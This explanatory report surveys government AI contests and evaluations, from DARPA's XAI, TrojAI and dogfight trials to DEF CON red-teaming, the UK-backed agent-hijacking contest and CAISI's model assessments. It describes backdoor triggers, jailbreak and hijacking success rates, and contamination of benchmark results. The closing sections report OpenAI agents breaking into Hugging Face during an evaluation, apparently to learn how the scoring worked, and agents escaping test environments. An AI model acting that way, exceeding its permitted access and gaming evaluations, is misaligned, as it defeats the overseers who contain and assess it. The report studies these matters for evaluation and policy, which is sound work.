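
- **Understanding.** Could users predict what the system would do in a new case, and say where it was strong or weak?
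- **Trust.** Did users rely on the system when it was right and overrule it when it was wrong?
- **Task performance.** Did users make better decisions with the explanations than without them?

The teams also asked people how satisfied they were, and some tested whether users could correct the system.

Explanations can increase a user's trust in an AI without improving her decisions. Suppose an AI sorts 100 aerial photographs into damaged and intact bridges and gets 80 right. An analyst who accepts every answer also gets 80 right. Useful explanations might help her catch 12 of the 20 mistakes while overruling four correct answers, for a total of 88. Explanations that only sounded convincing might leave her at 80 but make her more confident. The worse explanations could therefore score higher in a survey of how much she trusted the system.

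In a 2021 retrospective, the programme's managers and two colleagues counted about 12,700 participants across the teams' studies. Researchers guided about 1,900 of them, in person or by video, and the other 10,800 did the experiments on their own, for example on online platforms.

People preferred systems that gave explanations, and explanations were most valuable when users needed to know how the system reached its decisions. But they improved performance only when the task was hard enough that users needed help, and the effort of reading them could cancel the benefit. They helped more when the AI was wrong, particularly in unusual cases. One team found that people trusted a system significantly more if they could also give it advice. There was also some evidence that training a system to explain itself could make it more accurate, contrary to the common belief that explanation must reduce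 accuracy.

The managers concluded that no single kind of explanation suits everyone. A developer looking for a bug needs a different explanation from an operator with seconds to decide. That is plausible, but one would also expect this conclusion from 11 teams working on different problems with different participants. The studies could show that one team's explanations helped its users, but not whose method was best or whether explanations in general were better in 2021 than in 2017. Most participants were not the military analysts and operators DARPA hoped to help, and the managers were assessing their own programme.

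### DARPA's programme on deception

In 2019 DARPA announced another programme, Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), to address attacks that fool a network by altering its input, such as a printed pattern that makes an object detector miss a person. GARD's researchers worked on the theory of such attacks, defences meant to work against many of them, and ways to test those defences. A fixed set of misleading pictures makes a poor test, because an attacker who knows the defence will design new ones. GARD therefore produced Armory, a software testbed for repeatedly trying attacks against defences. It also produced APRICOT, a collection of more than 1,000 photographs of printed attack patterns in real scenes, and supported IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, which IBM had released before the programme began. Outsiders can run these tools themselves, which may have made them easier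 to adopt than a contest entry that had to run on a government server.

### What one score gained and lost

TrojAI's single score could make failure clear. When no detector reached 0.6 in October 2024, the teams could not reasonably claim that the problem was nearly solved. XAI had no comparable number, so almost any team could report that its explanations helped somebody. But XAI did measure what DARPA cared about, whether people made better decisions. A TrojAI detector could top the leaderboard without revealing to a buyer what the trigger was or what it did. Weight analysis gave only a probability, while trigger inversion at least produced a candidate trigger to examine.

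An academic contest in 2024 combined the two approaches. Its organisers planted 16 backdoors in one image network and asked entrants to produce pictures of the triggers. They then asked 100 people to identify each trigger from the pictures, choosing from eight options. Because the organisers had planted the backdoors, they knew the correct answers, which are normally unavailable when judging explanations. The Software Engineering Institute, one of TrojAI's testing partners, came second. From its pictures, 92% of people recognised a clownfish and 85% a fork. Only 3% recognised an apple, well below the 12.5% expected from guessing, so those pictures evidently misled people.

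Later interpretability research drew partly on both programmes. The abbreviation XAI became a common name for the field, and DARPA funded some lasting work. For example, MIT researchers on one team developed network dissection, which labels units inside a network with the visual concepts that activate them. But two of the most widely used explanation methods, LIME (2016) and SHAP (2017), came from university researchers outside the programme and appeared too early for XAI to have prompted them.

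Much recent work is in mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal parts to work out the procedures it has learned. AI companies have done a large share of this work. TrojAI's researchers used a tool from this field, the sparse autoencoder, to study how a backdoor works inside a language model. The tool breaks a network's internal activity into simpler features. It grouped words into sensible themes, but the researchers had difficulty isolating the backdoor with it.

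## DARPA's simulated dogfights and the flight tests that followed

DARPA's Explainable AI programme studied whether people trusted machines to the right degree. The agency began its work with fighter pilots by showing them that a machine could win. In its AlphaDogfight Trials of 2019 and 2020, eight teams wrote programs that flew simulated jets in dogfights, close-range battles between aircraft within sight of each other. The trials were preparation for Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a programme to put such software into real aircraft. The main safety risk is a collision with the ground or another aircraft, which can injure people in real flight but not in a simulator.

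### Eight teams and one pilot

The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory built the simulator and ran the contest, as its staff members DeMay, White and colleagues (2022) describe in *AlphaDogfight Trials*. The teams ranged from large defence contractors to a firm of four people, according to DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020). There was no prize money. After two trials against the laboratory's programs and a practice round against one another, the teams met in a three-day final in August 2020. The best four entered a knockout with 20 fights per match.

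| Match | Fights won |
|---|---|
| Semifinal: Lockheed Martin against PhysicsAI | 13–2 |
| Semifinal: Heron Systems against Aurora Flight Sciences | 17–2 |
| Final: Heron Systems against Lockheed Martin | 16–4 |
| Heron Systems against an F-16 pilot | 5–0 |

Heron was a company of about 30 people. The pilot, whom DARPA identified only by his call sign, Banger, had more than 2,000 hours in the F-16 and had recently graduated from the Air Force's weapons instructor course. He never hit Heron's jet. Lockheed Martin's team reports that its program also beat a graduate of that course 5–0. Five straight wins against one person are a small sample, consistent with a true win rate as low as 55%.

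The programs also had better information than any pilot gets. The simulator gave them the opponent's exact position, speed and orientation, without sensor errors. A pilot has to work these out by watching the other aircraft. In Sandboxx News' *AI WINS FLAWLESS VICTORY AGAINST HUMAN FIGHTER PILOT IN DARPA DOGFIGHT*, an F-35 instructor described this as the hardest part of a dogfight. Banger's virtual reality headset showed an icon that pointed towards his opponent, but he still had to look and react. Unlike a pilot in a real aircraft, he could make violent turns without feeling the strain.

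Brett Darcey, Heron's vice president, agreed in Overt Defense's *Exclusive Interview* (2020) that the program had a great advantage. He said the aim was to show that people should take the technology seriously.

### Learning by trial and error

Both finalists used reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. Many times a second, the program reads the state of the fight and sets the jet's throttle and control surfaces. It receives a number called a reward, and training adjusts the program to favour choices that lead to higher total rewards.

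In the contest, the basic reward was damage to the opponent. Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, give the formula. Guns were the only weapon, and the simulator did not model individual bullets. A jet did damage for as long as its opponent was inside a narrow cone in front of its nose, between 500 and 3,000 feet away. At a distance of $d$ feet, the damage per second was

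$$D = \frac{3000 - d}{2500}$$

This gives damage of 0.2 at 2,500 feet, 0.8 at 1,000 feet and 1 at 500 feet. At distances closer than 500 feet, the damage was zero. A jet lost if its health ran out or it flew below an altitude of 1,000 feet, and a fight with no winner after five minutes was a draw.

An untrained program hardly ever gets its gun on target, so rewarding only that would teach it almost nothing. Pope and colleagues, who built Lockheed Martin's entry, therefore added rewards for partial success, such as pointing the nose closer to the opponent. They trained three programs with different rewards. One tried to get behind the opponent and stay there. The other two attacked from any side, but one earned more for close shots and the other earned the same at any range. A fourth program, the selector, chose among the three ten times a second. Training took up to a month for each of the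 three and up to a week for the selector.

The finished system was sensitive to tiny changes. On a different type of graphics chip, the same software gave outputs that differed by about a millionth. Because it acted 50 times a second, these differences could add up and turn a win into a loss. The team dealt with this by cutting off the extra decimal places during training.

Heron used one network for everything from handling the jet to tactics, with a simpler reward based mainly on aim and distance. In a question-and-answer session after the contest, Heron engineer Ben Bell said the final program had trained against 102 others with different designs and rewards, according to Tech Monitor. Darcey said the program had 31 years of simulated flight experience. The program adjusted the controls only about ten times a second, which Bell thought made its flying smoother and its aim steadier than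 its rivals'.

### Hand-written rules

Aurora, a Boeing subsidiary, combined reinforcement learning with hand-written rules and traditional control theory. Hussain, Gaudio and colleagues (2021) explain in *The intersection between Machine Learning & Guidance, Navigation, and Controls (GNC)* that Aurora wanted a program whose behaviour people could understand. They report that Aurora came third. It lost heavily to Heron but finished ahead of five other teams.

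Darcey told Janes that some rivals had relied on expert systems, which are collections of hand-written rules, but he did not say which rivals. The published results therefore don't allow a fair comparison between rules and learning. Georgia Tech Research Institute had interviewed fighter pilots about how they fly and came sixth, so drawing on human expertise did not guarantee a high place.

The contest suited reinforcement learning. The simulator ran faster than real time, so a program could get years of practice in a few weeks. The simulator also followed the conventions of OpenAI Gym, a popular toolkit for reinforcement learning, and the laboratory supplied opponents that had learned by playing. But researchers had already used the method to beat experts at Go and StarCraft II, and others had tried it on simulated dogfights. DARPA probably did more to bring the method to defence contractors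 than to change what AI researchers worked on.

### Why head-on attacks paid

Heron's program usually turned straight towards its opponent, fired, and veered away at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision, according to the Center for Public Integrity. In training, pilots normally may not pass within 500 feet of each other or attack head-on. The distance rule prevents accidents and also makes sense in combat, where a pilot who destroys an enemy at very close range may fly into the debris.

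Pope and colleagues list no penalty for a near miss or a collision in the contest's scoring, and the damage formula rewarded close attacks. Suppose two jets fly straight at each other at a constant speed, and one keeps its gun on target from 3,000 feet. Turning away at 800 feet instead of 500 shortens its attack by 12% but reduces the damage it does by 23%, to $(2200/2500)^2$ of the full amount.

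This helps to explain the final. Lockheed Martin's program hit its opponent slightly more often than Heron's did, but from farther away. Inside 800 feet, it tended to break off its attack to reposition for another pass, but it usually didn't survive long enough to make one. Pope and colleagues suspect that this caution was an unintended result of training, in which they gave the jets ten times their normal health to make fights last longer. They suggest that their program would be a more trustworthy wingman where survival matters most. They have an interest in saying so, but the formula did put a cautious program at a disadvantage.

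Heron's program learned to attack head-on without being told to. Darcey thinks the programs in training had become so good at ordinary manoeuvres that many of their fights ended in draws. Those that tried head-on shots won more often, and Heron kept the winners. Bell told Sandboxx News that the program would attack if it had a 51% chance of a kill. This is reasonable when the penalty for a loss is one point. If every failure were fatal, a pilot who took ten such chances would have about a 1 in 840 chance of surviving.

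Banger said afterwards that his opponent had not been limited by a pilot's training, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial*. In its announcement, DARPA acknowledged that the program had won in a "limited environment" and praised its aggressive manoeuvres, but did not mention the training rules. Those rules wouldn't apply in a real war, and Bell argued that a tactic can scare pilots and still be effective. The contest couldn't test this, because a fight ended as soon as one jet's health ran out, before its debris could endanger the other jet.

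### A penalty or a hard limit

The contest did have one safety rule, the 1,000-foot floor. Lockheed Martin's team turned it into a penalty during training. At a height of $h$ feet, the program lost

$$\frac{4}{1 + e^{(h-1300)/20}}$$

points at each step. The penalty is almost zero at 1,500 feet, 0.3 at 1,350, 2 at 1,300 and nearly 4 at 1,200, so it rises well before the jet reaches the floor.

A program trained with a penalty may still take the penalised action if the reward is larger. The selector could earn up to 5 points for a well-aimed shot, so even after the altitude penalty, a shot at 1,200 feet could leave it about 1 point ahead. In 300 test fights, the version that Lockheed Martin entered never lost by flying below the altitude floor, but an earlier version trained with the same penalty did so seven times. The team also penalised getting too close, but only when a program was chasing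 an opponent from behind and might overshoot, so the penalty did not cover head-on passes.

A hard limit works outside the learned program. Separate software checks the jet's height, speed and position, and takes over if the jet gets too near a limit. It has to act early, because a jet can't simply stop as the robots in DARPA's vehicle races could. Suppose a jet is descending at $v$ feet per second, the recovery begins after $t$ seconds, and it then reduces the rate of descent by $a$ feet per second every second. Before it levels out, the jet loses

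$$vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

feet. If $v$ is 300, $t$ is 0.5 and $a$ is 130, the loss is about 500 feet, so the software must take over at 1,500 feet to protect a floor of 1,000.

Such a limit doesn't depend on what the program has learned, and no reward can outweigh it. But it will interrupt some manoeuvres that would have ended safely, and it covers only dangers that engineers have foreseen and sensors can measure. Penalties are still useful, since a program that had never learned to avoid the floor would keep triggering the limit.

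### Into the air

In December 2022, ACE's teams loaded their programs into the X-62A, an F-16 the Air Force had modified for experiments, according to DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). Two pilots sat in the cockpit in case something went wrong. The jet also had a "safety trip system". The Air Force Research Laboratory says this system let its engineers change a program and fly it again within hours.

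The teams had made 21 test flights by September 2023 and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software in the process (DefenseScoop, 2024). Engineers often changed the software overnight and flew it the next morning. The number of changes suggests that the software still needed a lot of work after it succeeded in a simulator, though some changes may have added new abilities rather than fixed faults.

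In September 2023 the X-62A flew mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. Because both jets carried people, safety had become a requirement for flying. The two jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, according to Flying's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft*. A jet at that speed covers 2,000 feet in little more than a second, but the distance is four times the minimum in the training rules and 20 times that of Heron's closest passes.

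### Did pilots come to trust it?

DARPA said in 2020 that ACE would measure pilots' trust on real aircraft. It has since publicised the flights and software changes but does not seem to have published any trust measurements. The public evidence is mostly opinion and demonstration. For example, Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall rode in the X-62A in May 2024 while software flew it at more than 550 miles per hour (Copp, 2024, *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride*).

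The people involved also meant different things by trust. Colonel Dan Javorsek, who ran the trials for DARPA, said he would consider them a success if they convinced just a couple of pilots. Bell thought trust came from a high rate of success. Darcey said people working with an AI must understand what it will do and why. Darcey also said Heron's program could not yet accept human input. Darcey's kind of trust is closer to what a pilot needs, because a 5–0 win doesn't help anyone recognise when the program is about to make a mistake.

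The contest gave no points for interpretability. Hussain and colleagues, whose team had tried to provide it, concluded that performance and interpretability "are hard to balance".

### The work in 2026

Later tests have begun to remove the perfect information the programs had in 2020. D'Urso (2026) reports in *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* that the X-62A intercepted airborne targets 27 times over eight flights in April 2026, using data from a real infrared sensor. An interception is simpler than a dogfight, but the software had to work with what the sensor could detect.

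DARPA (2026) announced in July that AI had moved beyond one experimental jet and was flying F-16s from the regular fleet, which contractors had converted under ACE. A pilot stays on board to monitor the software and can turn it on or off with a switch. The jets are now used in a newer programme, Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements, which aims to let pilots command teams of uncrewed aircraft in combat beyond visual range. Brigadier General James Valpiani, who managed the programme until July, said that "many hard questions remain" about how well combat AI will perform and how far people can trust it in war.

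## Government tests of general-purpose AI models since 2023

In most of the earlier contests, an agency used funding or prizes to get people to build something that did not yet exist. TrojAI and the AI Cyber Challenge still worked that way in the 2020s. But companies now build the leading general-purpose models with their own money, and no public testing body could afford to fund a rival. CAISI, for example, had about $15 million for 2026, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Governments therefore test models that companies have already built, much as NIST has long tested face recognition software.

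Nearly all the models in these government tests are large language models trained in broadly similar ways, so a test can hardly move the field from one research paradigm to another. It might still lead a company to fix a fault it would otherwise have left alone, or to tune its next model for whatever the testers measure.

### Hackers at DEF CON

In August 2023, at the DEF CON hacking conference in Las Vegas, eight companies let the public try to make their language models misbehave. This is a form of red-teaming, an organised attempt to make a system fail in order to measure its weaknesses. AI Village, SeedAI and Humane Intelligence organised the event with White House support. Mislove (2023) called it the first public event of its kind in *Red Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks*, written for the White House science office.

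Contestants had 50 minutes and 21 tasks, and the winners' prize was a graphics card, according to *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security*. The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge Initial Data*, match tasks to principles in the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, so a government document helped determine what counted as a failure. For example, the task of getting a model to claim a qualification it didn't have, such as a therapist's licence, came under "notice and explanation".

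The event drew 2,244 people, who sent more than 165,000 messages, according to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*. They held over 17,000 conversations, which, spread evenly over eight models and 21 topics, comes to about 100 for each combination. That is too few to reliably distinguish a model that failed 20 times in 100 from one that failed 30 times, so the event was better suited to finding kinds of failure than to comparing companies.

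The contest was entirely about safety, but the prize went to the attackers. A company whose model resisted every attack would have gained only good publicity. Humane Intelligence published the findings in a report. Some of its authors worked for Cohere and Google, which both had models in the test. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* quotes them as saying they did the analysis independently, though government and corporate partners saw the report before publication. The companies presumably studied the conversations, but it is hard to find a model change that any of them credited to the event.

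### NIST's ARIA pilot

Red-teaming shows what a determined person can make a model do, and says little about what happens to someone who only wants help with dinner. NIST's Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI programme (ARIA) tried to cover both. NIST's *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) sets out three levels of testing:

- **Model testing** checks whether an application can do what its developer claims.
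- **Red-teaming** puts it under deliberate pressure.
- **Field testing** looks at how people use it in ordinary conditions.

*Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, reports that five organisations submitted seven applications. The three test scenarios, TV Spoilers, Meal Planner and Pathfinder, were deliberately harmless. In TV Spoilers, an application had to discuss a series without giving away the plot. This was a safe stand-in for withholding dangerous information, though a model may have had far more training in withholding dangerous information than in avoiding spoilers.

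Experts annotated the conversations, and the testers filled in questionnaires about their impressions of the applications. NIST combined the answers in a "measurement tree", in which each branch summarises the scores below it, up to an overall result at the top. Anyone can trace where a score came from and change how the branches combine, which can change the result. Suppose one meal planner scores 0.80 in model testing, 0.50 in red-teaming and 0.90 in the field, and another scores 0.70, 0.70 and 0.75. The first wins on a plain average, by 0.73 to 0.72. If red-teaming counts for half the total and the other two for a quarter each, the second wins by 0.71 to 0.68.

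The pilot was meant to test whether the three kinds of testing could be combined, and NIST (2025) concluded that they could. It had seven applications and an experimental score, so developers had little to compete over and little reason to change anything.

ARIA also included more adversarial testing. In late 2024 Humane Intelligence and NIST held an online qualifying round open to any adult living in the United States. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) explains that the organisers wanted a varied group of testers and a wider public role in AI governance. A two-day event followed in Arlington, Virginia, where around 40 researchers found 139 new ways to make leading systems fail, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*. The government never published the results, reportedly for political reasons. Companies may have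 heard about their own failures privately, but their customers and competitors could not learn from them. The older contests had spread their findings by publishing their methods and results.

### The UK-backed contest for AI agents

Besides giving bad advice, an AI agent can do harm by deleting files or sending money. From 8 March to 6 April 2025, contestants around the world tried to make AI agents break their rules in a competition sponsored by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and others. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes 44 scenarios, each with a simulated set of tools, a forbidden outcome and detailed criteria for judging whether it had occurred. The organisers hid the agents' identities from the contestants and released new scenarios in four weekly waves. AISI and its American counterpart coordinated the judging, so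 the companies did not judge their own models.

Contestants made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models, and more than 60,000 succeeded, or about one in 30. An attacker can try repeatedly, which raises the chance of success. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, 20 attempts would succeed at least once about half the time, and 100 attempts would do so 97% of the time. The real attempts were not equally good or independent, but the contest's organisers similarly found that nearly all the agents broke most of the rules within 10 to 100 attempts.

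The organisers also found little connection between how capable a model was and how well it resisted attack. More capable models are often more robust to ordinary distribution shift, but that robustness apparently doesn't extend to deliberate attacks.

This contest scored safety more directly than DEF CON had, because its organisers published attack success rates for individual models. They warned that OpenAI's o3 might have looked weaker because it was added after contestants had practised for weeks. The sponsoring companies had good reason to use the contest's findings, but the published results measure only the attacks, not later repairs.

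### How CAISI grades a model

CAISI evaluates individual models and compares them with others. In September 2025 it tested three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and four American ones on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the best American model solved over 20% more software and cybersecurity tasks than the best DeepSeek model. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to obey an outsider's malicious instructions as agents built on leading American models. When testers used a common method of bypassing safeguards, that DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

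To compare models across many benchmarks, CAISI uses a method from school testing called item response theory. It treats each model as a pupil with ability $\theta_i$ and each task as an exam question with difficulty $\delta_j$. The chance that the model solves the task is

$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \delta_j)}}$$

CAISI finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results, then converts the abilities to a scale on which each additional 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. In its evaluation of DeepSeek's V4 Pro model, CAISI (2026) gave the model 800 points, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek's model solved half the time, Opus 4.6 should therefore succeed about 76% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

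CAISI concluded from these scores that DeepSeek's model was about eight months behind the leading American ones. CAISI reasonably gave equal weight to mathematics, science, software, cybersecurity and abstract reasoning, but the combined estimate hides differences between these fields. DeepSeek's model was slightly ahead of Opus 4.6 in mathematics and well behind in cybersecurity, so the estimate would not help a school choose a mathematics tutor.

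### Are models trained to the test?

DeepSeek's own figures put V4 Pro about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old. CAISI's put it level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. One possible reason is contamination, in which test questions or close copies of them get into a model's training data. A selection of CAISI's results gives some support to this:

| Benchmark | Test data | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
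|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | Public | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | Public | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (security puzzles) | Public | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | Seen by few outsiders | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | Unpublished | 78% | 60% | 44% |

DeepSeek's model was one point behind Opus 4.6 on the public science questions and 16 points behind on PortBench, which no developer could have trained on. PortBench's secrecy can't fully explain the difference, because the model was also 14 points behind on the security puzzles, which are public (CAISI estimated its score there from a sample). DeepSeek had not reported results for the last three benchmarks in the table, and it may have chosen the ones on which its model did well. The science scores are also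 so close to 100% that they leave little room for a gap. CAISI reported the difference between the two sets of results but did not say what caused it.

A second case looks similar. The Chinese company Z.ai described its GLM-5.2 as roughly between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at programming. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model scored well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, and that its mathematics scores fell by 5% to 10% without a special prompt that Z.ai had supplied. CAISI used the prompt, which isn't cheating, but an ordinary user might not.

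The evidence is therefore suggestive. It is consistent with developers training on the tests, but also with a milder practice in which they work hardest on the kinds of task found in well-known benchmarks. That practice would still mean that tests steer developers' work, but these would mainly be academic and company benchmarks.

Testers have responded by keeping their questions secret. In October 2026 Scale AI announced DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale developed it with CAISI, and the government chose the subject, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, said that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, so governments need their own. His company sells such tests, but the table above partly supports his claim. In Scale's trial of about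 30 models, the best answered roughly 67% of the questions correctly. Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question could be dangerous, and Scale found no sign that they refused more often as the risk rose and the benefit fell.

A secret test has a cost of its own, since outsiders can't check whether its questions are fair.

### Whose interests do the comparisons serve?

That drawback matters more when the tester has a stake in the result. President Trump's AI Action Plan told CAISI to study and publish evaluations of Chinese models. When CAISI published its first DeepSeek evaluation, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI also scored models on a political measure, how often they repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives. In a later evaluation, NIST reported that Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese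 company Moonshot AI, agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese and 7% in English. One can reasonably object that such comparisons are instruments of trade or security policy.

CAISI's defence rests mostly on its methods. It committed to its benchmarks before seeing DeepSeek V4 Pro's results, so it could not pick the unflattering ones afterwards. It also reproduced some of the developers' own scores to check that it was running their models properly. And it has published findings that don't help American companies. In 2025 it said DeepSeek's models cost more to use than a comparable American one, but in 2026 it found V4 Pro cheaper on five of seven benchmarks. None of 31 publicly known attacks hijacked GLM-5.2, and CAISI judged it probably more secure against hijacking than other models whose weights anyone can download.

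The safeguard comparisons are harder to defend as a test of what customers get. CAISI tested the American models with the filters that their makers run around them. It ran the Chinese models on its own servers and acknowledged that results from their makers' services might differ. This is a realistic test of an open model, because anyone who downloads the model can run it the same way or remove its refusals altogether. It is less informative about what users of Z.ai's own service get.

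On balance the measurements look honest, and politics mainly affects the choice of what to measure and publish. That choice narrowed in 2026. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that administration officials told CAISI in June to pause its public reports on model reviews while agencies carried out a new executive order. Senator Budd's office (2026) published his letter questioning the White House about the halt. Yet NIST lists three assessments since then, all of Chinese models (GLM-5.2, its successor GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3). In 2024, CAISI's predecessor had published tests of American models, carried out with the British institute before the models were released. The recent reports show how vulnerable Chinese models are to attack, but cover the newest American models only where CAISI uses them for comparison.

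### Did developers respond?

CAISI and the British institute included safety in their assessments, which developers often don't do. Z.ai published no results for GLM-5.2's hacking ability, its resistance to hijacking or its safeguards. CAISI measured all three and found that the model refused most openly malicious requests about hacking but none of ten tasks that involved developing an attack. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders. The two institutes presented the results as preliminary, but published them days before Moonshot planned to release the model's weights, when a warning could still have been useful.

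Transformer points out that nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies is legally obliged to listen to CAISI. It also notes that the documents OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and those Anthropic published with Mythos and Fable each list several weaknesses found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. The British institute may find more simply because it has more than three times CAISI's staff. The comparison may also understate CAISI's influence, because OpenAI said in September 2025 that it had fixed security flaws CAISI found in its ChatGPT Agent.

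This is the best evidence that government testing changes models, and it comes from private work with companies before or after a release, not from public scores. Testers find a particular fault and tell the company, which fixes it. Such repairs make a product safer, but Wayne's speech tests had a much broader influence because their public ranking gave losing teams a reason to change their whole approach. There is no comparable evidence that DeepSeek or Z.ai changed a model because of a CAISI report. GLM-5.2's better resistance to hijacking could have come from customer pressure or general progress.

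### When the test is the hazard

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during one of OpenAI's own cybersecurity evaluations. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that about 700 agents had joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the evaluation's scoring worked.

Earlier sponsors had considered the dangers of testing a runaway vehicle or an aircraft in flight, which an official with a radio switch or a pilot in the cockpit could handle. With capable agents, the skills needed to pass a hacking test could also let the agent escape, and testers often switch off some safeguards to see what a model can do. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), published in October, lists ten voluntary practices for companies that train or evaluate such agents, including monitoring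 for unexpected activity, checking the containment before restarting and notifying the government. Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026) reports that Representative Suhas Subramanyam sought to add containment rules to that bill.

### The law in December 2026

Testing of new AI models in the United States is still voluntary. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House finalised a framework for testing models' hacking ability in August. The White House had not released the text by 10 September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The administration later refused to give important documents about the framework to a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information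 on AI Testing Framework*. A secret standard may influence the companies that see it, but other researchers can't work towards it or point out its faults.

CAISI has no permanent director. ABC News reports that officials there were recently asked to answer informally to a White House office. Some critics fear this will let politics or the industry alter its findings, while others think it could bring the centre more prominence and money.

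Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models itself, restrict their sale and fine their makers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month, after both disclosed that agents had escaped from test environments. It is uncertain whether the Act applies to such cases, because some lawyers argue that its research exemption covers them.

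*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes three proposals that would give the United States a similar power. The FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, and the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. None is law, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them if Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends in January.
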